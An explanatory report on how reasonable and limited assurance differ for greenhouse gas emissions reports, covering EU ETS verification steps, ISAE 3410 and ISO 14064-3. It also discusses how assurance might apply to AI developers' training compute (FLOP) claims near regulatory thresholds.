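# Reasonable and Limited Assurance for Emissions Reports and AI Training Compute Claims

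## Two levels of assurance and the claims they are attached to

Assurance is an independent check on a report that somebody else has prepared. It ends in a signed opinion, given at one of two levels, for the people who will rely on the report. Suppose a cement works reports that it emitted 412,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year and hires an outside firm to check the number. Under reasonable assurance, the higher level, the firm states that in its opinion the emissions report "is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with" the rules for calculating emissions. Under limited assurance, the lower level, the firm states only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the report departs from those rules. Both wordings come from the model opinions in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3410, Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements*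 (2012), a national printing of the international standard for checking greenhouse gas reports.

The reported tonnage is the same under both opinions and may be equally right or wrong under either. The opinions differ in how thoroughly the firm checked it. A firm that had glanced at three fuel invoices could truthfully say that it had noticed nothing amiss, so the negative statement is about as informative as the search behind it. In the positive statement, the firm takes a view on the number itself, so it needs enough evidence to support that view.

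### What the terms mean

The outside firm is the verifier, which accounting standards call the "practitioner". The company measures and calculates the figure, and the verifier tests it. Accountants call this an attestation engagement. The newest international standard, which appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), covers only these engagements.

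The verifier judges the figure against criteria, the rules by which the company had to calculate it. The criteria determine whether the works must count its quarry trucks and which emissions factor (the ratio that converts a litre of fuel into a quantity of gas) it should apply. Without them, 412,000 tonnes can't be judged correct or incorrect, because two honest engineers could draw the plant's boundary differently and reach different totals. Under ISSA 5000, the verifier must evaluate whether the criteria are suitable. Criteria set by law, or by a recognised body that followed a transparent process, are presumed suitable unless there are indications otherwise, but criteria the company develops itself are not.

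The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, excluding any uncertainty that the monitoring rules permit. The regulation governs verification in the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), the carbon market in which power stations, factories and airlines hand over one allowance for each tonne they emit. Leaving a kiln out of the report is a misstatement, but a fuel meter reading that is 1% off is not if the rules allow the meter to be up to 2% off.

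Most reports contain small errors, so the verifier asks whether the errors are material, meaning large or important enough to change what a user of the report would do. To judge size, which is the easier part, the verifier adds the errors together and compares the total with a numerical cut-off called the materiality level. At a cut-off of 5%, the cement works' total error would have to exceed 20,600 tonnes to be material by size alone. Three understatements of 8,000 tonnes would each fall below that level, but their total of 24,000 tonnes would exceed it.

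Under the EU regulation, a misstatement is also material if it could affect how the authority treats the report, and a verifier may treat an error below the cut-off as material where its size and nature justify that. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, has a similar test for a wider audience. In the model opinions in its *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), misstatements are material if they could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions. Such tests set no fixed threshold. An error of 1% hardly matters in most reports, but if the reported figure is half a percent below a legal limit, an error of that size can mean the limit was exceeded.

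The two levels of assurance differ in how much verification risk the verifier accepts. Verification risk, which accounting standards call engagement risk, is the risk that the verifier gives a clean opinion on a materially misstated report. The European Commission treats it as a function of three other risks: that the data contain errors in the first place, that the company's own controls let them through, and that the verifier misses those that remain. The verifier directly controls only the last, and lowers it by doing more or better work.

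For reasonable assurance, the verifier reduces the risk to what ISSA 5000 calls an "acceptably low level". The EU regulation calls this "a high but not absolute level of assurance", and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC, 2024) likens it to the assurance in an audit of financial statements. For limited assurance, the verifier may stop while the risk is still above that level. The assurance must still be "meaningful" in the verifier's professional judgment, but this minimum is low, because the work need only be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". ISSA 5000 also sets a loose upper limit by describing limited assurance as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

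None of these definitions contains a probability, so a regulator cannot tell from the standards whether limited assurance means being 70% or 90% sure. Two limited opinions with identical wording can rest on quite different amounts of work. The lack of a number matters less for reasonable assurance, because the verifier has to gather enough evidence to support a positive opinion.

"Limited" describes the depth of the check, not its result, and an engagement at either level can end in a modified conclusion that is unfavorable to the company. IFAC distinguishes three kinds. A verifier gives a qualified conclusion when a problem is material but confined to part of the report, gives an adverse conclusion when misstatement is both material and pervasive, and disclaims any conclusion when there is too little evidence to form one.

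### Checks that are not assurance

Several other services look much like assurance from outside, and companies do not always take care to keep them apart in their publicity.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the firm agree on a list of steps in advance. The firm might compare the cement works' twelve monthly gas bills with its emissions spreadsheet and report that eleven matched. The firm gives no opinion on whether 412,000 tonnes is right, and readers draw their own conclusions. Limited assurance is easy to confuse with this because a limited assurance report also describes the steps the verifier took. But in a limited assurance engagement, the verifier chooses the procedures and is responsible for a conclusion. The guidance in ISAE 3410 says that verifiers should not describe their procedures in a way that suggests an agreed-upon procedures engagement.

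Certification attests that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard. The cement works could hold a valid certificate for its environmental management system and still publish the wrong tonnage, because the certificate covers how the company is run, not whether any one figure is correct. Accreditation attests that a verifier is competent to do the work. National accreditation bodies grant it, and EU ETS verification firms need it before they can sign a verification report.

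A regulator's inspectors act for the state and can start penalty proceedings, whereas a verifier works under a contract with the company and its main sanction is to refuse a clean opinion. The EU regulation requires the verifier to act in the public interest and to be independent of both the company and the authorities that run the carbon market. The regulator therefore receives the opinion as outside evidence and can still inspect the company itself.

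### Who uses which level

EU law does not let companies in the carbon market choose their level of assurance. The verifier must aim for a verification report that concludes with reasonable assurance, and the regulation's definitions do not include a lower level. A recital ties this level to the report's use, because the European Commission wanted an opinion on which a report could be "verified as satisfactory". The level matters because the emissions total determines how many allowances a company owes, so a company that underreports saves money that its honest competitors have paid.

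Elsewhere, companies mostly obtain limited assurance. The best regular evidence is *The State of Play*, a survey that IFAC runs with two other accountancy bodies. It covers about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions, with 100 from each of the six largest economies and 50 from each of the other sixteen. IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) reports that 75% of the companies obtained assurance on their sustainability disclosures for 2024. According to Morrison's *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (2026), 83% of the engagements in the same survey provided limited assurance. In the United States, the share was 99%. Assurance has spread quickly since 2019, when 51% of reporting companies obtained it, but most of the growth has been in limited assurance.

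The 83% is a share of engagements, not companies, and those engagements cover water use, workplace safety and many other topics as well as carbon. But at least in the United States, nearly all companies that get assurance get it on carbon. The Center for Audit Quality's *S&P 500 Companies’ Sustainability Reporting and Assurance Practices* (2025) reports that 362 companies in the S&P 500 had some assurance on their 2023 data, and 360 of them had it on greenhouse gas emissions. Most chose limited assurance. A typical corporate carbon report with any assurance is therefore probably assured at the limited level.

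Assurance may also cover only part of a company's footprint. Scope 3 emissions arise outside a company's own operations and purchased energy, for example from suppliers or business flights. More than 340 S&P 500 companies reported the most common scope 3 categories, but a little over 180 obtained assurance on them. A reader who sees the word "assured" on a report's cover therefore has to check inside which figures were assured.

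The level of assurance also varies with the kind of firm that signs the opinion. Audit firms issued 59% of assurance reports worldwide in 2024 but only 32% in the United States. An earlier review, IFAC (2023), found that accountancy firms issued limited assurance reports, whereas other providers issued limited, reasonable and "moderate" assurance under a variety of standards. IFAC would like reporting rules to lead eventually to reasonable assurance for all sustainability information. Because IFAC represents the profession that would sell much of the extra work, there is reason to want independent evidence that reasonable assurance achieves more than limited assurance.

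### The standards

Verifiers in the EU ETS follow the Commission's Accreditation and Verification Regulation. Engineering and certification firms commonly use ISO 14064-3, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for verifying greenhouse gas statements. ISAE 3410, the IAASB's standard for the same task, covers both reasonable and limited assurance. Its successor, ISSA 5000, covers all kinds of sustainability information, including greenhouse gas figures.

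IAASB (2025) announced that it would withdraw ISAE 3410 when ISSA 5000 takes effect, for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The new standard keeps the basic distinction between reasonable and limited assurance. For a company that reports by calendar year, it will first apply to the 2027 figures, unless the company's verifier adopts it early, so opinions under ISAE 3410 should keep appearing through 2027. Verifiers can go on using a local version of ISAE 3410 where national law requires it, but according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), they cannot then claim to comply with the international standards.

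### A number of FLOP

Some AI developers now have to report their training compute, a figure that resembles the cement works' tonnage. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, like litres of fuel burned, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

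A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would take just under twelve days at full speed. Training runs never reach full speed, and at 40% of it the job would take about a month.

Some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, measured in FLOP. The EU AI Act, for instance, sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The developer calculates and reports whether its model is above or below the threshold. Much like a company in the carbon market, the developer would bear the duty, does the calculation, and holds most of the records that could prove it wrong.

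The consequences of an error differ, though. In a carbon market each tonne costs about the same, so a company that understates its emissions by 1% saves roughly 1% of its bill. With a compute threshold, the consequences depend on whether the error changes which side of the threshold the model falls on. A developer that reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP could have undercounted by a third and its model would still be below the EU threshold. If a developer reports 9.95 × 10^24 and the true count is 1% higher, its model is above the threshold. The second report is a near-threshold claim, meaning that a plausible error could change which side it falls on. A 1% error there is material because of its consequences, even though a verifier who considered only its size might accept it.

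No assurance standard obviously applies to a FLOP count. ISSA 5000 does not fit, because a FLOP count is not sustainability information in any ordinary sense. ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, is more likely to apply, but the verifier would first have to establish that suitable criteria exist for counting operations.

A regulator could require a positive opinion (reasonable assurance) on a training compute figure, as the EU does for tonnes of carbon dioxide, or accept the negative form (limited assurance) that most companies obtain for their carbon reports. The negative form is less demanding, but it may only weakly support a claim that a 1% error would make false.

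## How a verifier reaches reasonable assurance on an EU ETS emissions report

Before a verifier can sign a positive opinion on the cement works' 412,000 tonnes, it must complete the steps that the European Commission sets out in Regulation (EU) 2018/2067. The Commission last amended that regulation in June 2025, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025). The amendment extended the rules to new kinds of report, such as airlines' reports on the non-CO2 warming effects of flights, and added checks on low-carbon fuels. It did not change the definitions of misstatement and reasonable assurance. In July 2026, the EU's legal database still listed the June 2025 text as current.

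### What the verifier has to conclude

Article 3(19) defines reasonable assurance as a "high but not absolute" level of assurance, and Article 7(1) requires the verifier to work "with the aim of" issuing a report that reaches it. Because the rule requires only the aim, a verifier that works properly and still lacks evidence has not broken it. The verifier must then report that it could not reach reasonable assurance, and can't issue a limited assurance opinion instead.

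Under Article 3(6), a misstatement is material if it exceeds the numerical materiality level or could affect how the authority treats the report. Article 23 sets that level for emissions reports at 5% of the reported total for most installations, including the cement works, and for airlines emitting up to 500,000 tonnes a year. The level is 2% for the largest installations and for airlines emitting more than 500,000 tonnes.

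A misstatement of any size can be material if it could change how the authority treats the report. Suppose a plant reports 24,900 tonnes and has left out 150. The omission is 0.6% of the total, far below the 5% threshold, but it means the plant actually emitted 25,050 tonnes. A plant that emits more than 25,000 tonnes needs the authority's approval before its verifier may skip the site visit, and a smaller plant does not, so the omission could change which rule the authority applies.

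Article 3(5) excludes permitted uncertainty from the definition of misstatement, and the monitoring rules set thresholds for that uncertainty in steps called tiers. If the works' weighbridge meets its threshold, the remaining imprecision does not count as a misstatement, however many tonnes it comes to. Article 19 requires the verifier to confirm that the information behind the company's uncertainty calculation is valid, which in practice means checking evidence such as calibration certificates.

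A clean opinion therefore means that the company measured with methods the rules accept and that the verifier is highly confident the resulting figure contains no material error. The plant's true emissions could still differ from the reported 412,000 tonnes by somewhat more than 5%. Verifiers also need a rule, set in advance, for how much measurement uncertainty is acceptable. Without one, they have no agreed way to distinguish honest imprecision from error.

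### The three risks behind the amount of testing

The regulation defines three risks that together make up verification risk. Inherent risk (Article 3(16)) is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before considering the company's controls. Control risk (Article 3(17)) is how prone the figure is to misstatements that those controls will not prevent or correct in time. Detection risk (Article 3(1)) is the risk that the verifier misses a material misstatement.

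A clerk at the cement works might copy the weight of each truckload of coal from a paper delivery note into a spreadsheet, about 600 times a year. Inherent risk would be high because typing errors are easy to make and one wrong conversion factor would affect every load. Control risk would be lower if a colleague compared the spreadsheet with the suppliers' invoices each month. The verifier would still have to find any remaining errors.

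Article 3(18) gives no formula for combining the three risks, but auditors often multiply them, as in this invented example. Suppose the verifier wants a verification risk of at most 5% and puts inherent risk for the coal figure at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%, so the verifier's tests must catch a material misstatement at least seven times out of eight. If better controls brought control risk down to 10%, detection risk could rise to 62.5%, and the verifier could test much less. In practice, a verifier is more likely to grade each risk as high, medium or low, but weaker controls still mean more testing.

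Whatever the risk analysis shows, Article 14 requires the verifier to test the data directly and not just rely on the company's controls.

### Planning the work

Article 8 requires the verifier, before it signs a contract, to assess the risks of taking on the job, whether its accreditation covers this kind of plant, and whether it has enough competent people. The verifier must also estimate how much time the work needs. Article 9 lists the factors in that estimate, including the complexity of the plant, the quality of its controls, the location of its data and the materiality level.

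Article 9 also requires the contract to let the verifier charge for extra time if, for instance, it finds errors or the data are more complicated than expected. This matters because the company chooses and pays its verifier. Under a fixed fee, the verifier would have to do unpaid work on each problem it found, which would give it a reason to stop looking for them.

*The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), a short European Commission guide for companies, recommends starting the first analyses by September of the reporting year. The verified report is due by 31 March of the next year, or up to a month earlier in some countries. An early start gives the company time to correct mistakes and the verifier time to check the corrections.

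Article 10 lists the documents that the company must give the verifier. The most important is the monitoring plan, in which the company describes how it will measure or calculate each source of emissions. The authority approves the plan in advance, and the verifier then uses it as the reference point for the whole check. Article 7(5) requires the verifier to report any breach of the EU monitoring rules it discovers, even if the authority approved the plan.

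In the strategic analysis under Article 11, the verifier works out what kind of plant it is dealing with by reviewing the sources of emissions, the measuring equipment and the route the data take from meter to report. It also checks that it has the latest approved monitoring plan and that the company notified the authority of any changes. If the cement works began burning old tyres in June, for example, the plan may need a new method for them. If a significant change has not yet been approved, the verifier must advise the company to obtain approval, and may have to repeat some of its work afterwards.

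Next, the verifier carries out a risk analysis under Article 12, identifying the inherent risks, the controls meant to deal with them, and the risk that those controls fail. The company must also make its own risk assessment, and the verifier must tell the company if it has overlooked something relevant.

Article 13 then requires a verification plan that includes a programme of activities, a test plan for the company's controls and a sampling plan for its data. When choosing the size of a data sample, the verifier must consider the inherent and control risks, the results of its analytical procedures, the materiality level, how much each item contributes to the total, and the requirement that its opinion give reasonable assurance. Because of that last requirement, the same risks would justify a smaller sample for limited assurance.

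Suppose that 260,000 of the works' 412,000 tonnes come from limestone, which releases carbon dioxide when the kiln heats it, 140,000 from coal and 12,000 from diesel. The materiality level is 20,600 tonnes. An error of about 8% in the limestone figure or about 15% in the coal figure would reach that level, but omitting the diesel entirely would not. A sensible sampling plan therefore spends most of the effort on limestone and coal. The plan must still cover the diesel, because the verifier also has to check that the report includes every source and because several small errors can add up.

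Under Articles 12 and 13, the verifier must revise the risk analysis and the plan when it finds additional risks, and must also adapt its work if the risk proves lower than expected. The European Commission explains in the regulation's recitals that every part of the process should be strongly linked to the analysis of risks, so a fixed plan would not be enough.

### Testing the figure

The verifier first follows the data flow under Article 14, from the primary source, such as a weighbridge ticket, through each spreadsheet and database to the emissions report. It also checks that the company's controls are documented, used and effective. If the company stopped its monthly comparison with invoices in May, for example, the verifier can't rely on that control for the rest of the year. It has to assume a higher control risk and check more delivery notes itself.

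Under Article 15, the verifier uses analytical procedures to test whether the numbers are plausible, looking for odd trends, outliers and gaps. It checks the totals before detailed testing, checks the totals and the underlying data during it, and repeats the analysis at the end to make sure the company has resolved the errors correctly. If the works produced as much cement as last year but reports 9% less coal, the company needs to explain the difference. It may have burned tyres instead, but Article 15(4) requires evidence for the explanation, such as invoices for the tyres.

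Such comparisons take little effort and are good at finding large or sudden errors, but they often miss an error that repeats every year because the trend looks normal. To find repeated errors, the verifier needs the detailed tests in Article 16. It traces figures back to their source, compares them with outside data, reconciles one set of records with another and redoes calculations. It also checks where the installation's boundary lies and whether the report covers every source inside it.

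Article 17 also requires the verifier to check that the company applied the approved monitoring method correctly, and Article 18 deals with missing data. If the weighbridge broke down for two weeks in August, the company has to fill the gap, normally with a method from the monitoring plan or another one approved by the authority. If the company could not get that approval in time, the verifier must check that the substitute figures do not underestimate emissions, so that the company cannot lower its bill by losing records. The figures may overestimate emissions, as long as the error is not material.

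The verifier need not read all 600 delivery notes. Article 20 allows sampling where the risk analysis justifies it, but an error in the sample is a reason to investigate. Suppose the verifier checks 60 notes and finds one where the clerk recorded the wrong weight. The verifier must ask the company for the main cause. If the clerk misread a digit, correcting the entry may be enough. If the spreadsheet applies the wrong moisture content to every load from one supplier, the error affects all of that supplier's coal. The verifier then decides whether to do more tests or enlarge the sample, and which part of the data the company must correct.

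Article 21 normally requires a site visit. The verifier inspects the measuring devices, interviews staff, and checks the plant's boundary and whether all its emission sources are listed. The visit is particularly useful for finding omissions. If the company never listed a diesel generator behind the packing hall, testing the existing spreadsheet entries is unlikely to reveal it, but somebody walking around the site might see it. The verifier may also need to visit other places where staff process the data, such as the head office.

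### Correction and review

Under Article 22, the verifier must tell the company about the misstatements it identifies, and the company must correct them, including those far below the 5% materiality level. Only uncorrected misstatements go into the materiality assessment. For each one, the verifier asks the company for the cause, considers the misstatement's size, nature and circumstances, and adds it to the others.

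A non-conformity is an act or omission that goes against the emissions permit or the approved monitoring plan, and it can occur without any error in the data. If the plan requires a laboratory to test the coal every week and the works tested it monthly, the reported tonnage could still be right, but the verifier may be unable to tell. The verifier therefore has to assess whether the missing tests affect the data and could lead to a material misstatement.

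At the end of the verification, Article 24 requires the verifier to check the final figures, including any corrections, and to judge whether it has enough evidence and whether verification risk is acceptably low. Under Article 25, the verifier then gives the file to an independent reviewer who did none of the work under review. The reviewer examines the whole process and assesses whether the evidence supports reasonable assurance. The verifier may not issue the verification report until this review is complete.

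The internal file must show how the verifier reached its judgments, and under Article 26 the authority can ask to see it. Other safeguards are meant to stop a verifier from becoming too familiar with its client. According to the European Commission's guide for companies, a lead auditor who has checked the same installation for five years in a row must then take a three-year break from it. Staff from the accreditation body also observe verifiers on some site visits. These measures make careless work easier to discover, but they do not remove the conflict of interest that exists because the company pays the verifier.

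### The possible outcomes

Article 27 allows four opinion statements on an emissions report:

- The report is "verified as satisfactory", which the verifier may state only if the report is free from material misstatements.
- The report contains material misstatements that the company did not correct.
- The scope of the verification was too limited for the verifier to obtain sufficient evidence. Article 28 gives the permitted reasons, such as missing data, an unapproved or unclear monitoring plan, or a company that did not provide enough information.
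- Non-conformities leave too little clarity for the verifier to reach reasonable assurance.

The last two statements mean that the verifier could not establish that the tonnage was right, not that it is wrong. For the purposes of the carbon market, this also counts as a failure. The list has no equivalent of the qualified conclusion, in which a verifier accepts a report except for one material problem. Small uncorrected errors can remain in a satisfactory report, but the verifier must describe them and may also recommend improvements. Articles 29 and 30 require a follow-up at the next verification.

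The company sends the verification report to the authority together with its emissions report. The European Commission explains in the same guide that if the emissions report is not satisfactory, the authority must make a conservative estimate under Article 70 of the separate monitoring regulation. A conservative estimate is one that avoids understating emissions, so a company with poor records is likely to owe more allowances than it would with good ones. This gives the company a strong reason to cooperate, since withholding evidence could raise its bill.

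### What simplified verification relaxes

For simple plants, the full procedure can take more effort than the risk justifies. Articles 31 and 32 let a verifier skip the site visit if its risk analysis supports this, it can access all relevant data remotely, and the plant meets certain conditions. Eligible plants include those outside the largest category that burn only natural gas, measure it with a billing meter under legal control, and use standard calculation factors. Unmanned sites and offshore platforms that send their data to a central office can also qualify. The cement works would not normally qualify, because its emissions come from limestone as well as fuel.

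The verifier must still visit when it checks a plant's emissions report for the first time, when it has made no visit in the previous two reporting periods, and after significant changes to the monitoring plan. The authority must approve any decision to skip a visit, except at plants with low emissions. If later findings show a higher risk than the verifier expected, the verifier must visit even if the authority had approved skipping it.

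Other relaxations work similarly. Article 34 permits a simplified verification plan if the verifier records why it was justified. Under Article 34a, a virtual visit can replace a physical one in serious and unforeseeable circumstances, such as a public health emergency, but a physical visit must follow without undue delay. In the meantime, the verifier still has to reduce the risk to the level needed for reasonable assurance. The verifier gathers evidence differently, but the opinion uses the same positive wording and has to meet the same standard.

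Since the 2025 amendment, a report on a small airline's warming effects other than carbon dioxide counts as verified if an approved IT system produced it without any input or change from the airline. The European Commission exempts these reports from Articles 7 to 27, which include the duty to aim for reasonable assurance. The system runs automated checks, but this process is better understood as an alternative to assurance than as a simplified form of it.

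### Why a tonne with a price needs the higher level

At an illustrative price of €70 an allowance, under-reporting by 20,600 tonnes would save the cement works about €1.4 million. The company that would gain from the error also writes the report and keeps the records.

The European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2025), written for the separate EU carbon market in fuels for buildings and road transport, treats independent verification as essential in any emissions trading system because the data determine what companies owe. Such a system is also supposed to limit total emissions by limiting allowances. A plant that leaves a tonne out of its report has emitted that tonne without an allowance, so widespread under-reporting would let real emissions rise above the limit while the official accounts still balanced.

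Limited assurance is poorly suited to this purpose. The authority has to accept or reject a specific emissions figure, and a statement that the verifier noticed nothing wrong gives it weak grounds for accepting one. The authority would have to either repeat much of the work itself or let companies surrender allowances based on figures that nobody had checked in depth.

A carbon market could rely on inspections and penalties to discourage cheating instead of requiring reasonable assurance, as tax authorities do for the many returns that no auditor has seen. This would save companies the verification fees. But an inspector may find an error only years later, after the company has sold its spare allowances and other companies have used them to cover their own emissions. The EU procedure is meant to catch the error before the authority accepts the figure.

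## How limited assurance on a corporate carbon report differs in procedure and wording

Suppose the cement works stood in a country without a carbon market. No law would require its owner to hire a verifier, but the owner might publish the 412,000 tonnes in a carbon report for investors and, like most large companies, buy limited assurance on it. A clerk or a faulty scale could introduce the same mistakes into the same records, but the verifier would do less to find them.

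An accountancy firm would probably follow ISAE 3410. Where a requirement differs between limited and reasonable assurance, the standard prints the two versions in columns, with an L or R after the paragraph number. Paragraphs without a letter apply to both. The Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants (HKICPA) publishes an edition, *Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012), with revisions up to January 2024. Its requirements match the international text except in the ethics code they cite.

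### What stays the same

Limited assurance holds the company to the same rules as reasonable assurance. Materiality is the same at both levels (paragraph A48), so an error of 20,600 tonnes that would be material under reasonable assurance is also material under limited assurance. The criteria must be just as suitable (A26). If a large share of the emissions comes from leaks that nobody monitors, the uncertainty may be too high for any assurance engagement, including a limited one (A57).

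At both levels, the verifier must also reconcile the report with the underlying records, ask management about known or suspected fraud, and ask the company to correct the misstatements it finds, apart from trivial ones. A limited assurance verifier is therefore looking for errors of the same size as a reasonable assurance verifier, but does less work and is more likely to miss them.

### Where ISAE 3410 separates the levels

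| Part of the work | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal control (25L, 25R, 26R) | Ask about the control environment, the information system and the results of the company's own risk assessment | Also understand the relevant control activities and how the company monitors them; go beyond asking to check their design and whether they exist in practice |
| Risk assessment (33L, 33R) | Assess risks for the whole report and for material types of emissions | Also assess each kind of error within those types |
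| Tests of controls (38R, 39R) | No requirement | Test controls when relying on them, or when other evidence cannot be enough |
| Tests of data (40R) | No fixed minimum for each type of emission | Test details or use analytical procedures for every material type, whatever the risk |
| Analytical procedures (42L–43R) | Form an expectation; ask the company about surprises | Form an expectation precise enough to reveal a material error; get evidence for the company's answers |
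| Estimates (44L–45R) | Check that the methods are appropriate and consistent | Also test the estimate, test the controls over it, or make an independent one |
| Adjustments made while preparing the report (48L, 48R) | Ask about material ones | Examine material ones |
| Site visits (31, A74) | Decide whether visits are necessary; usually fewer sites | Decide whether visits are necessary; usually more sites |
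| Signs of a material error (49L, 49R) | Do extra work until the matter is settled | Revise the risk assessment and the planned work |

A colleague of the clerk is supposed to compare the coal figures with invoices every month, and the two levels of assurance require different checks on this internal control. A limited assurance verifier can ask the plant manager how the figures get into the report, hear about the monthly comparison, and check no further. If the colleague stopped doing it in May and the manager never found out, the manager's honest answer would be wrong. A reasonable assurance verifier must do more than ask, for example by looking at the completed comparisons. If it wants to rely on them and so test less of the data, it must also test whether they worked.

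The risk assessment is also coarser in limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the verifier considers separately whether the coal figure leaves out deliveries, contains wrong weights, includes deliveries from another year, and so on. The standard calls these categories assertions. A limited assurance verifier may use them but need only judge the risk for coal as a whole. The verifier could therefore rate coal as risky but use its few tests to look for the wrong kind of mistake.

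According to paragraph A90, a limited assurance verifier may rely more on questions to staff and analytical procedures, and less, or not at all, on tests of controls and evidence from outside the company. Where a reasonable assurance verifier might have the coal analysed independently, a limited assurance verifier might read the company's own laboratory results.

The analytical procedures are also weaker. For reasonable assurance, the verifier needs to predict a figure closely enough for a material error to stand out. For limited assurance, it may be enough to predict a direction. For example, if a cement works produced less, its emissions should have fallen. A reported fall of either 3% or 9% would pass that test, although at most one can be right. HKICPA adds that the verifier may use monthly instead of weekly data, or regional totals instead of figures for each plant. Errors in opposite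 directions can cancel out in such totals.

If the comparison turns up something odd, such as the 9% fall in coal that the works might attribute to burning tyres, the EU rules require evidence for the explanation. Under 43L, the verifier must ask about the difference and then decide whether the answer calls for more work. According to A90, the answer alone may often be enough if it fits what the verifier already knows about the company.

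ISAE 3410 does not require a site visit at either level, but in many reasonable assurance engagements the verifier will decide that it must visit every significant facility. Paragraph A15 suggests more than 15% of production volume as one possible test of significance. For limited assurance, visiting a selection of those sites may be enough. Paragraph A76 warns that where a company has several significant plants with direct emissions, the verifier may be unable to reach a meaningful level of assurance without visiting at least one. If no effective visit is possible, the verifier can study energy flow diagrams, questionnaires from plant managers or satellite images. A company with a single cement works could probably expect a visit at either level, but for limited assurance a company with twelve might have only three of them visited.

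A verifier giving limited assurance must still follow up warning signs. Suppose it visits the works and sees a second kiln that is not in the report. If this gives it reason to believe that the report may be materially misstated, 49L requires it to keep gathering evidence until it can conclude either that the kiln is unlikely to cause a material misstatement or that it does cause one. If the company cannot produce the records needed to decide, the verifier faces a scope limitation (a lack of necessary evidence) and would normally have to modify its conclusion. Much of the difference between limited and reasonable assurance is therefore in how likely the verifier is to notice the problem in the first place.

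### How ISO 14064-3 handles the lower level

An engineering or certification firm would more likely use ISO 14064-3:2019, which the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Greenhouse gases* (2019) reproduces as a draft national standard. The ISO standard's main text describes reasonable assurance. Annex A, which is binding, sets out what changes for limited assurance, and Annex B adds non-binding guidance.

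| Part of the work | Limited assurance (Annex A) | Reasonable assurance (main text) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | Assume that they are reliable; test them if the risk assessment suggests it | Assess them as far as the risks require; test whether they work |
| Risk assessment | Consider the report as a whole | Also consider each kind of error |
| Analytical tests | Form a rough expectation; questions may resolve surprises | Consider how likely the test is to reveal a material error; get more evidence about surprises |
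| Estimates | Check them against the criteria; do more if the risk assessment suggests it | Test the controls over material estimates and make an independent estimate or range |
| Site visits | Visit the place that combines the data, unless its process is already familiar; choose others by risk | Visit at the first verification and in seven other listed situations, unless the verifier can justify staying away |
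| Evidence-gathering plan | Update it mainly for potentially material errors | Update it until there is enough evidence |

ISO 14064-3 and ISAE 3410 agree on most of the procedure for limited assurance. Under both, the verifier relies mainly on questions and analytical procedures, and must pursue a possible material error once it becomes aware of one. The standards differ most over internal controls. ISO 14064-3 allows the verifier to do less than for reasonable assurance because of an "underlying assumption" that the company's controls are reliable. ISAE 3410 requires the verifier to learn less about the controls than for reasonable assurance, but doesn't assume they are reliable.

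The assumption would be hard to defend if the verifier had never examined the company. Annex B tries to address this by explaining that a verifier typically accepts a limited assurance engagement only after an earlier reasonable assurance engagement, when it already knows the company's data systems. A reporting programme might require reasonable assurance every five years and allow limited assurance in between. The guidance advises against limited assurance at the start of a programme, before anyone has assessed the controls.

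The ISO guidance expects reasonable assurance to come before limited assurance. ISAE 3410 sets no such order, so a company can begin with limited assurance and never go further. Since limited assurance is so common, many companies have probably never had a reasonable assurance engagement. The ISO guidance is sensible, but because it is only in Annex B, a verifier can depart from it and still comply with the ISO standard.

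The standards also treat site visits differently. Under Annex A of ISO 14064-3, a limited assurance verifier who doesn't already know the process must visit the place where staff combine the data. For a large company this may be the head office, so the verifier could meet the requirement without visiting a plant. Under ISAE 3410, the practitioner uses judgment to choose which sites to visit at both levels of assurance.

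For estimates, the step up to reasonable assurance is larger in the ISO standard than in ISAE 3410. The ISO verifier must both test the controls over a material estimate and produce its own estimate or range, whereas under paragraph 45R of ISAE 3410 it can choose one of three approaches. The ISO standard is not quite consistent about tests of controls in general. Its main text says the verifier "shall" test them, but Annex B describes such tests as "an expectation, but not a requirement". A company comparing quotes for reasonable assurance should therefore ask which tests of controls each verifier plans to do.

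Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality also prints a rule that a verifier may not change the level of assurance during an engagement. To change it, the verifier has to document the reasons and start a new verification, and it can't use the lower level to get around missing evidence. ISAE 3410 has a more general rule that the verifier must not agree to change the terms without a reasonable justification. Its example of an unjustified request is a company asking to exclude certain emissions because the verifier would probably have to modify its conclusion about them. Without such rules, a company whose reasonable assurance engagement was going badly could ask to finish it as a limited one.

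### The wording of the two conclusions

The ISAE 3410 model reports call the positive statement ("is prepared, in all material respects") an "opinion" and the negative one ("nothing has come to our attention") a "conclusion". To prevent confusion, the limited assurance report also states that the verifier does not express a reasonable assurance opinion.

In ISO 14064-3, the example of a positive conclusion is that the emissions figures "present fairly, in all material respects" what the company emitted. The example of a negative conclusion is that, based on the work done, "there is no evidence" that the emissions statement "is not materially correct". This wording is arguably worse than ISAE 3410's because, taken literally, it could mean that no such evidence exists, when the verifier knows only that it found none.

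A limited assurance report usually describes the verifier's work at greater length than a reasonable assurance report, even though the verifier does less. A reasonable assurance report needs only a brief description, because readers can assume that the verifier gathered enough evidence for an opinion. The description matters more in a limited assurance report because, according to A142, readers must understand the procedures to understand the conclusion. The report must also state that the procedures were less extensive and the assurance "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

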